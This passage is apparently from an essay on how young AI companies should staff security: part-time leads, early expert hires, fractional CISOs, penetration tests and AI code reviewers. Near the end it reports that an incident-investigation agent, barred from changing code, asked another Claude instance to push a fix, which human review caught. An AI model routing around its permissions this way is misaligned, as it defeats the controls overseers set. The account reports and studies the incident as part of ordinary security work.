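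Answering the questionnaires also became easier. Paré collected his answers in one document, which grew into a library that Recurve could send before a customer asked. According to Paré, the company won contracts worth millions of dollars over this period without slowing its work on new features.

Paré described his own work in a post on his employer's website that ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. He doesn't say how many incidents Recurve had before or after. He was also not a typical engineer, because he had been interested in security since high school, and Recurve had no model weights to protect. Still, his account shows that, contrary to the first objection, one part-time lead could keep a security programme going for two years.

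### When a deadline comes

People tend to put off part-time duties when they have deadlines. A researcher who has to deliver a model on Friday will postpone reviewing who has access to what, and may have another deadline the Friday after. Paré concedes that engineers are often so busy that they overlook security concerns.

Sharing security work also takes engineers away from their other work. When PostHog advertised for its first application security engineer, it said its infrastructure engineers were spending part of their time helping its one security specialist sort through alerts instead of building infrastructure. It wanted the new hire to fix that.

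Supporters of the arrangement reply that managers have to reduce the person's other work. *Your Startup Doesn't Need a Security Team. It Needs a Security Champion* says that security work added to a full schedule won't happen. A rota helps because the person on duty has less other work that week. Some measures also make up for the time they take, as Terraform did at Recurve.

A founder can check whether the champion's hours are protected by looking at what the champion did last month. It is harder to know whether they will stay protected in a bad quarter, when a big customer is threatening to leave and every engineer is working late. Most of the evidence on this comes from people describing their own teams, and the field studies are only mildly encouraging. In *Integrating Log-Based Security Analytics in Agile Workflows* (2026), staff were willing to keep using a fraud-detection tool provided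 that someone clearly owned and maintained it. *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD* (2025) found that automated security tests barely disturbed a team's daily work, but suggested having dedicated workers set them up.

If the owner reports two months running that nothing got done because of deadlines, the founders should conclude that the arrangement isn't working. Holloway's *Growing a Security Team* (2023) lists other signs, such as incidents, a backlog of customer questionnaires, and a founder whose time the company needs elsewhere.

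### Problems that generalists don't see

The more serious objection is that generalists don't know what they are missing, so they can finish every task on their list and still be in danger from something nobody thought to include. Paré says normal development wouldn't have turned up many of the bugs he found, because looking for ways to exploit software takes a different mindset from making it work. He thinks any reasonably complex product will have significant security bugs if nobody has actively tested for them.

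But Paré doesn't think the testing always takes great skill. Before Recurve adopted a popular open-source login program, he ran a routine scan on it with a standard tool. The scan found a flaw that could let an attacker trick a company's server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, possibly to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. The program's maintainers had missed it, even though one of them was a leading finder of login flaws. They fixed it within a day of Paré's report.

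Ken Kantzer's experience supports both sides. He co-founded PKC Security, which audited the code of more than 20 startups, according to Changelog's *Lessons from 5 years of startup code audits*. In about a fifth of the audits, his team found a security hole so bad that they told the client to fix it immediately, and he couldn't remember one that was very clever. So a generalist with a scanner and some training might have found these holes. But the startups' own engineers hadn't fixed them before the outside audit.

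Another reply is that a company can make some mistakes impossible. *Security*, a founder's account of a small software firm, describes how the firm built a platform that gave developers no way to write the most dangerous kinds of database command. New graduates used it to write complex applications that passed penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. This reply needs little evidence, since people can't make mistakes that their tools don't allow. But such a platform prevents only the mistakes its designer foresaw, and this designer plainly knew a lot about security. The founder also warns that a firm that thinks it is doing well can easily get a false sense of security.

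The best numbers for this side come from the games company Riot Games. Koen Hendrix, a manager in its security department, sorted its development teams into four levels by how they talked about security and dealt with his department. He then compared the levels using 2017 data from Riot's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. tl;dr sec's *(in)Secure Development*, a summary of his 2019 talk, gives these differences from the lowest level, where teams largely ignored security:

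| Measure | One or two advocates in the team | Security a regular topic | Security on everyone's mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost of a bug | 20% lower | 35% lower | 45% lower |
| Average time to fix | 35% shorter | 55% shorter | 70% shorter |
| Average severity of problems found in internal testing | 30% lower | 35% lower | 42% lower |

The first column is close to what a startup would get by appointing a champion. But the advocates may not have caused the difference, because teams that talk about security may be better at engineering and so fix every kind of bug faster. Riot also had a security department throughout, so its figures don't show what would happen without one. They do suggest that ordinary developers' attitudes matter a good deal even where experts are available.

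To raise the lower levels, Riot had teams spend two or three minutes of each planning session on how a malicious user could abuse a new feature and how to prevent it. An AI startup could start doing this immediately. If it were about to let customers upload their own models, someone would probably ask what happens when a customer uploads a huge file to run up the startup's bill. But the team might not know that files in some common model formats can run hidden code when opened, in which case the discussion would miss the worse danger.

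## The case for hiring an expert early

Supporters of hiring a security expert early argue that existing staff won't ask for help with risks they don't know about. For example, an engineer who doesn't know that a model file can run hidden code won't ask anyone to check it. Supporters want an experienced person involved while a company of 10 or 20 people is still choosing its systems and forming its habits, because they expect both to be hard to change later.

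### Security debt

Security debt grows because a company keeps adding things that depend on its early choices. Holloway's *How Growth Affects Security* (2023) lists what a growing company accumulates, including copies of data in more places, more privileged accounts and more outside packages in its code. Rami McCarthy thinks most startups should begin with existing staff, but he also warns on ramimac.me that this debt builds up quickly. An expert hired too late may spend all their time fixing old design problems instead of preventing new ones.

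Suppose a five-person company trains models and sells access to them. In its third month, it puts its experiments, training data, weights and product all in one cloud account. Everyone logs in as an administrator, and its programs share one permanent key. Opening separate accounts for the product and the weights would have taken about a day.

Two years later the company has 45 employees and about 60 programs that use the account. A partner lab offers to share confidential data, provided that ordinary researchers' logins can't reach it. The engineers now have to take the old account apart:

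1. They find out which programs use the shared key. The account's logs help, but a billing program that runs once a quarter may not show up for three months.
2. They open new accounts. Cloud suppliers limit how many graphics processors a new account can rent, so the company has to apply for more before it can move any training.
3. They copy the data and weights to new addresses and correct every program that contains an old one. For 40 terabytes, the second copy costs roughly $900 a month until they delete the first.
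4. They work out what access each program needs. If they allow too little, a training run may fail overnight, and the quickest repair is to let the program read everything again.
5. They move the customers' product, keeping the old version ready in case the new one fails.
6. They switch off the shared key for a few weeks, see what breaks, and then delete it along with the leftover data.

Replacing the old key might take two engineers ten weeks, or 100 working days in total. Until they finish, anyone who steals it can still reach most of what the company owns. These numbers are guesses, but one day of precaution is so much less work than 100 days of replacement that it would make sense even if the company had only a 1-in-50 chance of needing it.

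A salary is harder to justify on these grounds. If an engineer costs $4,000 a week, the clean-up costs $80,000. An experienced security engineer might cost $250,000 a year, so the hire would have to prevent about three such clean-ups a year to pay for itself in engineering time alone. A careful generalist could also have avoided this mistake, since the big cloud providers' setup guides recommend separate accounts. Some debt also disappears when a startup abandons its product.

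The argument for hiring early is stronger for choices that engineering can't fully reverse. If a researcher trains a model on data that a customer supplied for another purpose, the only sure way to remove the data is to retrain the model without it. But even a company with an expert will build up some security debt. Anthropic had people working on security from early on and still needed its big catch-up effort in 2026.

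### Early hires and lasting habits

Working at startups that put off security led Moss to believe that the first 10 to 20 hires set a company's culture. The startups often did this after a funding round, when investors pressed them to hire many people fast.

Moss is generalising from a handful of employers, but researchers have studied a broader version of the idea called imprinting, in which an organisation keeps features of its founding period long after circumstances have changed. In the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, the sociologists James Baron, Michael Hannan and M. Diane Burton studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. Firms that changed their founders' approach to managing people lost more staff, especially long-serving ones, and those losses hurt later performance.

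This is decent evidence that early patterns are hard to change, but the study examined employment practices rather than security, and it doesn't confirm the figure of 10 to 20 hires. It also attributes those patterns mostly to founders. If that holds for security, a chief executive who reports her own mistakes may influence the company more than a specialist who joins as its eighth employee.

Still, timing probably matters, because new employees learn mostly by copying the people around them. If a company grows from 8 people to 40, an expert who joins at the start can choose the defaults that the next 32 will meet on their first day, while one who joins at the end has to persuade 39 colleagues to change practices that seem to work. If McCarthy is right that a first security hire can only nudge a company's culture, that is also a reason to hire early, when a small influence is enough.

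### Knowing what to ignore

In Bessemer Venture Partners' *How to hire and build your cybersecurity team*, Jason Chan, who used to lead information security at Netflix, says a security team could do 1,000 things but probably has time for ten. Someone needs the judgement to pick those ten and has to explain the choice to everyone else. Chan advises Bessemer, a venture capital firm that earns money when startups grow quickly, so the firm may worry less about the extra salary than a founder would.

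Suppose a startup's first automatic scan returns 300 warnings. The scanner ranks them by a general severity score that takes little account of how the company uses each piece of software. A generalist might spend six weeks working down the list. An expert might see within a day that most of the warnings concern packages that never handle outside data, and leave those to automatic updates. She would spend the rest of the week on a notebook server open to the internet and a key that someone published by accident.

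Companies can also waste effort on audits. For a SOC 2, the company largely writes its own list of controls, and the auditor checks whether it follows them. A team of twelve that copies a large company's template may commit itself to holding a committee meeting before every code change. McCarthy says an expert can keep a company from taking on controls that don't suit it, and recommends an article by the cloud company Fly.io about what it declined to do for SOC 2.

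Not every expert has this kind of judgement. Even Chan, after years at VMware and Netflix, found it painful to build a security programme from scratch when he went to help startups. Someone who has spent a career at a bank may know how to protect 50,000 employees and still choose the wrong ten things for a company of 15. McCarthy also considers the short-term measures well established, which leaves less for an expert to decide in the first months. He sees more need for expertise when a company is planning several years ahead or has an unusual product, for example one that depends on cryptography.

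Founders can't hire a security expert quickly. McCarthy warns them not to wait until they are overwhelmed. Few candidates have the right background for a first security job, and the best senior engineers have plenty of other offers. These engineers usually want a challenge they can win, so a company that is already far behind will find it harder to recruit them, particularly if they will carry the stress of its risks.

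If finding a security expert takes four months, the notice period two, and learning the company's systems another two, founders who start looking in January won't get much help until September. A company of 30 that doubles every year would have about 48 people by then. This delay is a good reason to start the search early, but it is weaker evidence that a company of ten needs an expert at all.

### What partners and customers ask for

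A young AI company may depend on one or two large partners that can leave at any time. Meta paused work with Mercor after the 2026 breach, and any supplier that holds a lab's secrets could lose business in the same way. Before sharing an unreleased model, a lab will want to know who can open it, how the company would notice a theft, and whom to call at night. A security lead can answer these questions in detail and refuse when a colleague wants to put the model somewhere convenient but insecure.

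According to Bessemer Venture Partners, large customers now often carry out detailed security assessments near the end of a purchase, when the startup has already spent months on the sale. Chan suggests that founders ask themselves whether they would feel comfortable answering a customer's question about security. If they wouldn't, he thinks it is probably time to consider an expert. He gives the example of a data analytics startup that stores sensitive customer data, which might need an expert from the first day. Many AI startups also store such data.

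Holloway's *When Should You Hire?* (2023) also treats detailed customer questions as a reason to hire, because the answers have to be accurate. A questionnaire might ask whether the company fixes every critical flaw within seven days. A founder who wants the sale ticks "yes", and the customer puts the promise in the contract. Three months later, a flaw turns up in an old tool that nobody can update without stopping a month-long training run. An expert would have limited the promise to systems that are exposed to the internet. McCarthy thinks experts are for setting limits like this, and that nobody should hire one just to fill in forms.

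A SOC 2 report can shorten these conversations. Chan says that having an outside assessor back a company's description of its security helps its sales team and builds trust. But a company can get through questionnaires without a specialist, as Recurve did with its part-time security lead. However, Recurve sold to utilities and did not have to convince a leading AI lab that its unreleased model would be safe.

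### Which laws apply to a young company

Most AI laws that require developers to protect their models apply only above a certain amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, 10^25 about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

| Law | Who has duties concerning model security | Duties of developers below that level | Status in early December 2026 |
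| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | above 10^26 operations: publish basic facts about new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | same thresholds | same, but report within 72 hours | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; no minimum revenue | above about 10^23 operations: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | in force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

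California's SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that their models might one day need further legislation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers had raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and dropped a plan for independent audits in response to opponents. California has since passed laws about AI auditors, but they don't require developers to have an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

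The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same clause on weights. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

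Europe's rules could apply to a well-funded startup. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10^25 threshold, or after it knows the model will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure, however few people it employs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A lab of 40 people with $14 million to spend on one training run should therefore plan for this duty before the run begins.

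Such a lab can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter requires adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life and covers insiders as well as outside attackers, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that startups should have simpler ways to comply where proportionate, such as exemptions from some reporting. Those would reduce paperwork, but the lab would still have to protect its weights.

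A startup that fine-tunes somebody else's model will rarely have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost more than about $4.6 million.

European data-protection law requires appropriate security from organisations of any size that handle personal data it covers. A five-person startup with European users therefore already has a legal duty to secure their data, though it doesn't have to hire a specialist to meet that duty.

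The AI laws may also reach small companies through their customers. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* predicts that most businesses won't fall under the act directly but may encounter it when customers check their suppliers. The firm sells legal advice to such businesses, so it has a reason to stress the point, but the prediction is plausible. A large lab that has published how it protects unreleased weights can hardly lend them to a startup without asking how the startup will protect them.

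### Cost, idle time and everyone else's attention

An expert who costs $250,000 a year would add 10% to the expenses of a ten-person company that spends $2.5 million a year. If the company had $5 million in the bank, it would run out of money about two months sooner. Holloway concedes that the role adds nothing directly to profit.

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends mostly on how much the company could lose. If a leak would end a $5 million contract, the hire pays for itself by making that loss five percentage points less likely. For a $500,000 contract, the hire would have to reduce the risk by 50 points, which is more than any candidate could honestly promise. A startup that tests unreleased models for a leading lab is closer to the first case, and one that sells a writing tool built on a public model is probably closer to the second.

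An expert may also run out of useful work. Once the basic measures are in place, a company of ten has only a few hours of routine security work a week. Chan expects a first hire to work with engineers, secure laptops, oversee compliance and talk to customers about contracts, but a company with three customers has few contracts to discuss. An expert with time to spare may invent rules that slow down research without protecting much.

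Supporters can answer that the company should hire an engineer with a security background and have that person build infrastructure too. DasSarma had a job like this at Anthropic in 2022. The company gets an expert's knowledge in early decisions without paying for an idle specialist. But the deadline problem returns, because this engineer will also have product work to ship.

Hiring a security expert early could help keep colleagues involved in security. At ten people, the expert knows everyone and can fix a notebook together with the researcher who wrote it, so colleagues get used to asking for help. Chan says security specialists have a reputation for always saying no, and have to undo colleagues' bad experiences with earlier ones. An early hire has fewer people to win over. However, colleagues may stop caring about security once someone else has it in their job title, which is McCarthy's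 sin-eater problem. Hiring early could make this worse, since people who have never done any security work may assume it was never their job.

Founders can reduce the danger by leaving each security task with its current owner, while the expert checks the results and takes on the problems nobody else understands. If the expert has every security task after six months, the founders should start handing some back.

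## Part-time advisers and AI tools in place of a hire

A startup can also get expert help without employing an expert. It can hire a security leader for a few hours a week, use a firm whose specialists serve many clients, or pay outsiders to try to break into its systems. AI tools now do some of the same work for a few dollars. People who favour this route, most of whom sell the help they recommend, argue that a young company needs a little of many kinds of expertise and that no single employee has them all.

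### Fractional CISOs

A fractional CISO, or virtual CISO, usually works remotely for several clients at once. They help the founders decide what to protect first, write policies, and answer questions from customers and the board. Ngac (2021), in *Virtual CISOs*, describes the job as planning and coordinating rather than hands-on work such as setting up firewalls. At a company of ten, an engineer therefore has to carry out most of what the adviser recommends.

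Published prices for a part-time security adviser range from $1,500 to $15,000 a month, mainly because they cover different amounts of time. Haugli's *vCISO Pricing in 2026* gives $1,500 to $4,000 for companies of up to 50 people, which would buy about 4 to 20 hours a month at the $200 to $400 hourly rates Haugli quotes. GoFractional's *Fractional CISO Cost & Rates* gives $9,800 to $14,000, but for 14 hours a week, which is typical for part-time executives of all kinds. Gupta, in *When to Hire Your First Security Person*, estimates $5,000 to $15,000. Haugli runs a firm that sells the service and GoFractional is a marketplace for part-time executives, so both benefit if the service looks cheap next to a full-time salary. GoFractional's rates also come from only 5 job posts and 125 candidate profiles.

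For the lowest price, a client can expect a risk assessment, five to ten policies, a monthly call, help with questionnaires and answers by email. Haugli lists on-call help with incidents only in packages that start at $8,000 a month. If a contract strictly limits hours, an incident can quickly use up the month's allowance, and each extra hour may cost $250 to $400. A company with nobody to do the technical work should expect to pay contractors another $2,000 to $10,000 a month, which Haugli says often doubles the bill.

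Haugli thinks an adviser should have no more than eight to ten clients. With ten clients and a 40-hour week, an adviser has four hours a week for each. If a researcher accidentally makes a storage area public the day after the monthly call, the adviser may not hear about it for weeks. Ngac worries that three clients could have incidents at the same time, forcing an independent adviser to choose between them. This could easily happen after an attack like the one on LiteLLM, which hit many companies at once.

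Advisers may also recommend products that their own firm sells, and a client can become too dependent on one adviser to switch. But an outsider has less to lose by giving the founders bad news. Ngac thinks that a company still needs someone inside to push the adviser's plan forward, but that a virtual CISO is better than no security advice.

### A security team shared among clients

Latacora, a security firm for startups, offers a larger version of the same idea. Latacora's *How we work* says a startup might need application security on Monday, cloud advice on Tuesday, a supplier review on Wednesday, audit work on Thursday and IT support on Friday. According to WorkOS's *Latacora is security for startups without the unicorn hire* (2026), one person at Latacora learns the client's systems as a whole and calls in specialists when necessary, such as a cryptographer, whom a startup might need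 for only fifteen minutes a year.

Latacora's staff comment on designs, review code changes as they come in, and answer engineers' questions in chat. They can also handle security questionnaires and check alerts around the clock. Contracts run month to month, though clients often stay for years. Latacora installs its monitoring tools separately for each client, so the client can eventually take them over.

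Laurens Van Houtven, a co-founder of Latacora, told WorkOS about a client that had decided years earlier not to put users' uploads on a separate web domain. Without that separation, a malicious script in an upload may be able to act as whoever opens it. The client has been tracking down such flaws one by one ever since, and Van Houtven thinks a single conversation at the design stage could have prevented them.

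Latacora's *Bit by bit* (2025) tells the best-known customer story, Notion's. In 2019 Notion was growing fast and large customers had begun to ask about security. One of its founders couldn't find the right person to hire, so the company signed up with Latacora instead. Dan Pyykonen, who joined Notion in 2021 and described himself as "an army of one", could ask Latacora to test a new feature and know that someone would do it. After four years, Notion's own team had gradually taken over the work.

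Both accounts are partly advertising. Latacora wrote up Notion to attract clients, and WorkOS is a client in which Latacora has invested. Neither account includes a price or the number of incidents the clients had. Latacora admits in *Figuring out fit* that most startups don't need full-time security, and suggests that a company already trying to write a job advertisement for a security engineer probably does. But in the Notion story, it tells readers that it is never too soon to get in touch.

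Latacora also wants the access an internal team would have. That makes sense for people hired to fix problems, but it gives attackers more valuable logins to steal. A startup that tests a lab's unreleased models would have to check whether its contract with the lab allows outsiders to have access to them.

Holloway agrees that young companies rarely need any one security role full-time and often need several part-time. But it warns that part-time help is very hard to find and even harder to manage, so it recommends hiring a generalist who can start the programme and grow with it. Finding people may have become easier since that guide came out in 2023, because GoFractional now promises a match in about three days. Managing them is probably no easier, because someone at the company still has to explain its systems to each adviser and make sure the advice leads to changes.

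A first security hire doesn't need to master every discipline, and nobody does. A hire who knows little cryptography can still recognise a cryptographic problem that engineers with no security background may miss, and pay a specialist for an afternoon. A shared team can also help spot such problems if it sees designs as they come up, as Latacora's staff do, but an adviser on a monthly call hears only what someone thought to mention.

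A security firm with many clients sees many attacks. In *Slopportunity knocks*, Shonaldmann (2026) writes that waiting two or three days before installing new packages would have mitigated most of the incidents Latacora has seen that began with a compromised package. The delay costs no money and would also have kept out the short-lived malicious versions of LiteLLM. Shonaldmann also argues that startups with a handful of employees now need measures they used to put off until they had 50 to 200, such as software on every laptop that looks for malware, with an outside firm investigating its alerts. Latacora sells this service, but a team of ten can't watch alerts all night.

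### Penetration tests

A penetration test runs for a fixed period and ends with a report that lists the flaws the testers confirmed, how they found them and how to fix them. The testing firm Blaze advertises tests for startups from $4,999. Gupta estimates $5,000 to $20,000, while Haugli gives a range of $10,000 to $50,000 or more for tests and formal audits.

Holloway's *Options for External Security Help* (2023) advises companies to tell testers about sensitive areas and known flaws, so that they don't pay to have those flaws rediscovered. It also suggests asking whether the fee includes checking the repairs. It treats a report with no findings as a reason for suspicion, since the testers may have run out of time or looked in the wrong places. Holloway recommends changing firms regularly because people find it hard to test systems they know too well. Latacora, by contrast, prefers to stay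 with a client for years, and that familiarity probably helps more with design advice than with testing.

A security test covers only the systems listed in the contract, as they are on the days of the test. A startup might pay $8,000 for a test of its website and get a good report, while a notebook server that nobody listed stays open to the internet. Its engineers may also rewrite much of the website within a month, and the report won't cover the new code.

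### An AI agent checks a website

OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked ChatGPT Work, an AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his personal website after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He described the results in *The Defender's Window*. The site is static, meaning every visitor gets the same fixed pages.

The agent found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. For example, nothing stopped strangers from forging email from his address, the site used an insecure version of a common code library, and one of his suppliers forwarded visitors' requests to another without encryption. The agent then spent about an hour fixing them. It changed settings through his browser, removed the library, moved the site to a different host and began phasing in protection against forged email.

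Brockman thought many of the issues probably weren't exploitable on their own, though an attacker might combine them with others. But he knew many of the settings only vaguely, so the agent supplied expertise he lacked. An operations manager could now get the same kind of help with a startup's website and email.

But this was an easy case, because the correct settings for email and encryption are well documented and much the same for everyone. Whether a particular researcher should have access to a partner's model depends on the contract, the project and the people, and someone would have to tell the agent about all of these. Brockman also doesn't mention any expert checking for what the agent missed. And an agent that can redirect a company's web traffic and email can cut off its customers by mistake.

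OpenAI sells the tool, and Brockman's advice to other organisations includes giving their security team an agent. For automating the handling of alerts, he suggests starting with read-only access and having a human make every decision. A startup without a security team can do this too, but the person making the decisions will have less security expertise to base them on.

### Anthropic's automated design review

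Anthropic has used AI for a harder job, which is to judge whether a planned product is safe to build. Jason Clinton, its deputy CISO, describes the system in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. It works in roughly four steps:

1. A product team submits a design document.
2. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, compares the design with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and suggests likely weaknesses and ways to reduce them.
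3. It looks up company policies, past decisions and related systems to fill in what the document leaves out.
4. If it rates the launch as low enough risk, the team can approve its own project.

Clinton says this "saved the majority of the AppSec [application security] team's time". He doesn't give hours or an error rate, and Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

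Anthropic allowed teams to approve their own projects only after it gained confidence in Claude's risk ratings. It also introduces new AI code reviewers gradually. At first, a human has to approve their comments, and the security team tests the reviewers by submitting malicious changes. Later, people check a sample of the automated approvals.

A startup with no expert could give a model its designs and ask the same questions. The startup would probably learn something useful, especially from a list of weaknesses that its engineers hadn't considered. But if the model rated a design as low risk, nobody at the company could judge whether that was right. The model would also have fewer written policies and past decisions to consult.

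The startup could pay an adviser to check 20 of the model's reviews. At half an hour each and $300 an hour, this would cost about $3,000. If the adviser found two serious mistakes, the founders would know not to rely on the ratings. Twenty correct ratings would be encouraging, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Someone also has to decide what each agent may do. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents but can't change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance to push a fix, and a human review step caught this. A startup whose agents run with an administrator's login may have no such step.

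For organisations without security staff, Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends basics such as automatic updates and hardware keys, and using managed services instead of running their own. Its advice to scan code with a leading AI model and filter out false findings is for organisations with a security team.

### How many flaws AI reviewers miss

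Two studies from late 2026 tested AI reviewers on real flaws, and neither came from a company that sells the models. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 code changes that had left vulnerabilities in widely used software such as Firefox. A model got credit only if it explained what was wrong. These are the results for five of the models:

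| Model | Flaws found | Average cost per review | Average minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The top three are too close to rank reliably. For less than a dollar, a startup can get a review that finds about three quarters of such flaws, but the eight models together still missed 23 of the 265.

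In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained the problem incorrectly. In one case, the program curl could keep using memory after releasing it, but four models reported that curl never released the memory. An engineer who trusted that report would fix the wrong thing and think the flaw was gone, while an expert would be more likely to notice the mistake.

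Tools made for security didn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model did in an ordinary coding tool, and cost about five times as much. Anthropic's security tool found 7.7 points more than the ordinary set-up on the tasks it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and gave people more findings to read.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three older models on flaws from Airbnb's own records. The models found 18% to 52% of the flaws when reviewing the changes that introduced them, and 37% to 71% when searching the code afterwards. The tests had only 40 and 49 cases respectively, so each figure could be off by 10 to 15 points. Claude Opus 4.7 opened no files before reporting that 12 of the 40 changes had no problems. These were mostly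 small, such as one-line settings changes, where a mistake about permissions is easy to overlook.

Airbnb could run this test because it had a collection of confirmed flaws that outside researchers, penetration testers and its own engineers had found over the years. A young company has no such collection, so it can't easily measure how well a tool works on its own code.

Neither study measured false alarms, which matter a lot to a small team. Anthropic expects the number of reported vulnerabilities to grow about tenfold within two years, and calls sorting them a bottleneck because it takes expert review. An AI model can help with the sorting, but its mistakes are still just as hard for a generalist to spot.

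These detection rates will soon be out of date. GPT-6 sol found 76% of the flaws in the Illinois test, while GPT-5.6 sol, the model Brockman used on his website, found 56%. If models keep improving this fast, startups will have less reason to hire someone mainly to read code, though an expert also negotiates with partners and decides who gets access to what.

### More code to check

AI also creates more code that someone has to review. Clinton says Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of it.

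Suppose a startup's engineers used to introduce ten security flaws a quarter, and nobody looked for them. With AI, they write eight times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, so they introduce 80. An AI reviewer that catches 75% of them would leave 20, twice as many as before. For the number left to fall below ten, the AI would have to write safer code than the engineers did, or the reviewer would have to catch more than 87.5% of the flaws.

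There is little evidence so far that AI-written code is secure by default. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 105 programming tasks, drawn from points where real projects had introduced a vulnerability. The best combination of coding agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. Some of the failures may have been code that didn't work rather than code that was insecure, and the tasks were chosen because people had got them wrong. *VibeGuard* (2026) cites a finding by CodeRabbit that AI-generated code had 1.7 times as many issues overall as human-written code, but CodeRabbit sells code reviews and so has a commercial interest in that result.

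The risk is greatest when nobody reads the code. In "vibe coding", a person tells an AI what they want and accepts the code it writes without looking closely. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) documents 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities in 200 publicly accessible vibe-coded applications, an average of about six each. At a startup, an operations manager might build an internal tool this way and connect it to customer data before any engineer knows it exists. Anthropic steers non-technical staff towards a company platform for hosting such tools, partly so that they don't set up their own hosting unnoticed.

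### What a combination costs

A startup doesn't have to choose between advisers, tests and AI tools. For a company of 15, a year of all of them might cost:

| Help | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractional CISO | $3,000 a month | $36,000 |
| Contractor for technical work | $2,000 a month | $24,000 |
| Penetration test | one a year | $10,000 |
| AI code review | 200 changes a week at $0.60 each | $6,000 |
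| Total | | $76,000 |

The quantities are guesses, and most of the prices come from sellers. Still, the total is less than a third of the $250,000 that an experienced security engineer might cost. It covers only about ten hours of the adviser's time a month, at $300 an hour, and doesn't include anyone to watch alerts at night or respond to an incident.

One employee also has to be responsible for the arrangement. That person keeps the adviser informed between calls, gets the problems found in a test fixed, and makes sure someone reads the AI reviewer's reports. This could take several hours a week and, like any other security work, is easy to put off before a deadline.

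Gupta sees a fractional CISO as an interim step before a first hire, who then runs the programme the adviser helped to build. He also suggests engaging a consultant for three months and offering them a permanent job if it goes well. In either case, the company needs to keep what the adviser produces. Haugli advises agreeing in writing that the client owns the policies and risk records, because otherwise the next person may have to start again.

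## What a first security lead is expected to do

Advisers and AI tools can point out problems, but someone inside the company, the security lead, has to fix them and prevent new ones. Most published descriptions of the job assume a full-time hire at a company that sells online software, though a part-time lead can follow the same plan more slowly.

### The first quarter

In a talk summarised in tl;dr sec's *Startup Security*, Evan Johnson divides a first security lead's job into four areas and suggests small first tasks in each. He thinks one person can get 95% of the way to a first version of all four in a quarter. Johnson was the first security engineer at Segment, which sells software for handling customer data, and at Cloudflare. He later co-founded RunReveal, so RunReveal's advice is not independent of his. The last column of the table below adds a simple test for each deliverable.

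| Area | First deliverable | Finished when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security engineering | a list of the company's critical secrets and who uses them | no engineer's laptop contains a permanent key to a live system |
| Detection and response | a basic incident plan and an address for reporting problems | a colleague chosen at random knows the address, and odd use of a cloud key sets off an alert |
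| Compliance | a list of the security promises the company has already made | the founders know which promises the company is not meeting |
| Corporate security | procedures for joining and leaving | the lead picks three former employees and finds no working accounts |

If existing staff have already done some of this, the lead can run the tests and move on. Founders are most likely to overlook the compliance task. Johnson found that companies often promise customers a future audit before they have any security staff, without knowing how much work it will be. The lead needs to know about these promises months in advance, for example in January if a salesperson has promised a SOC 2 report by June.

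Gupta suggests a timetable, which a company of 30 could adapt like this:

1. In weeks 1 and 2, the lead meets every team and lists the company's systems, data and access rules. Johnson recommends finding the few people who know where the old problems are and why someone built things that way.
2. In weeks 3 and 4, the lead fixes anything critical, switches on a scanner for leaked secrets and writes standard answers to customers' questions.
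3. From week 5 to week 13, the lead finishes the four deliverables and makes one larger change, such as removing permanent keys.
4. In the following quarter, an outside firm runs a penetration test.

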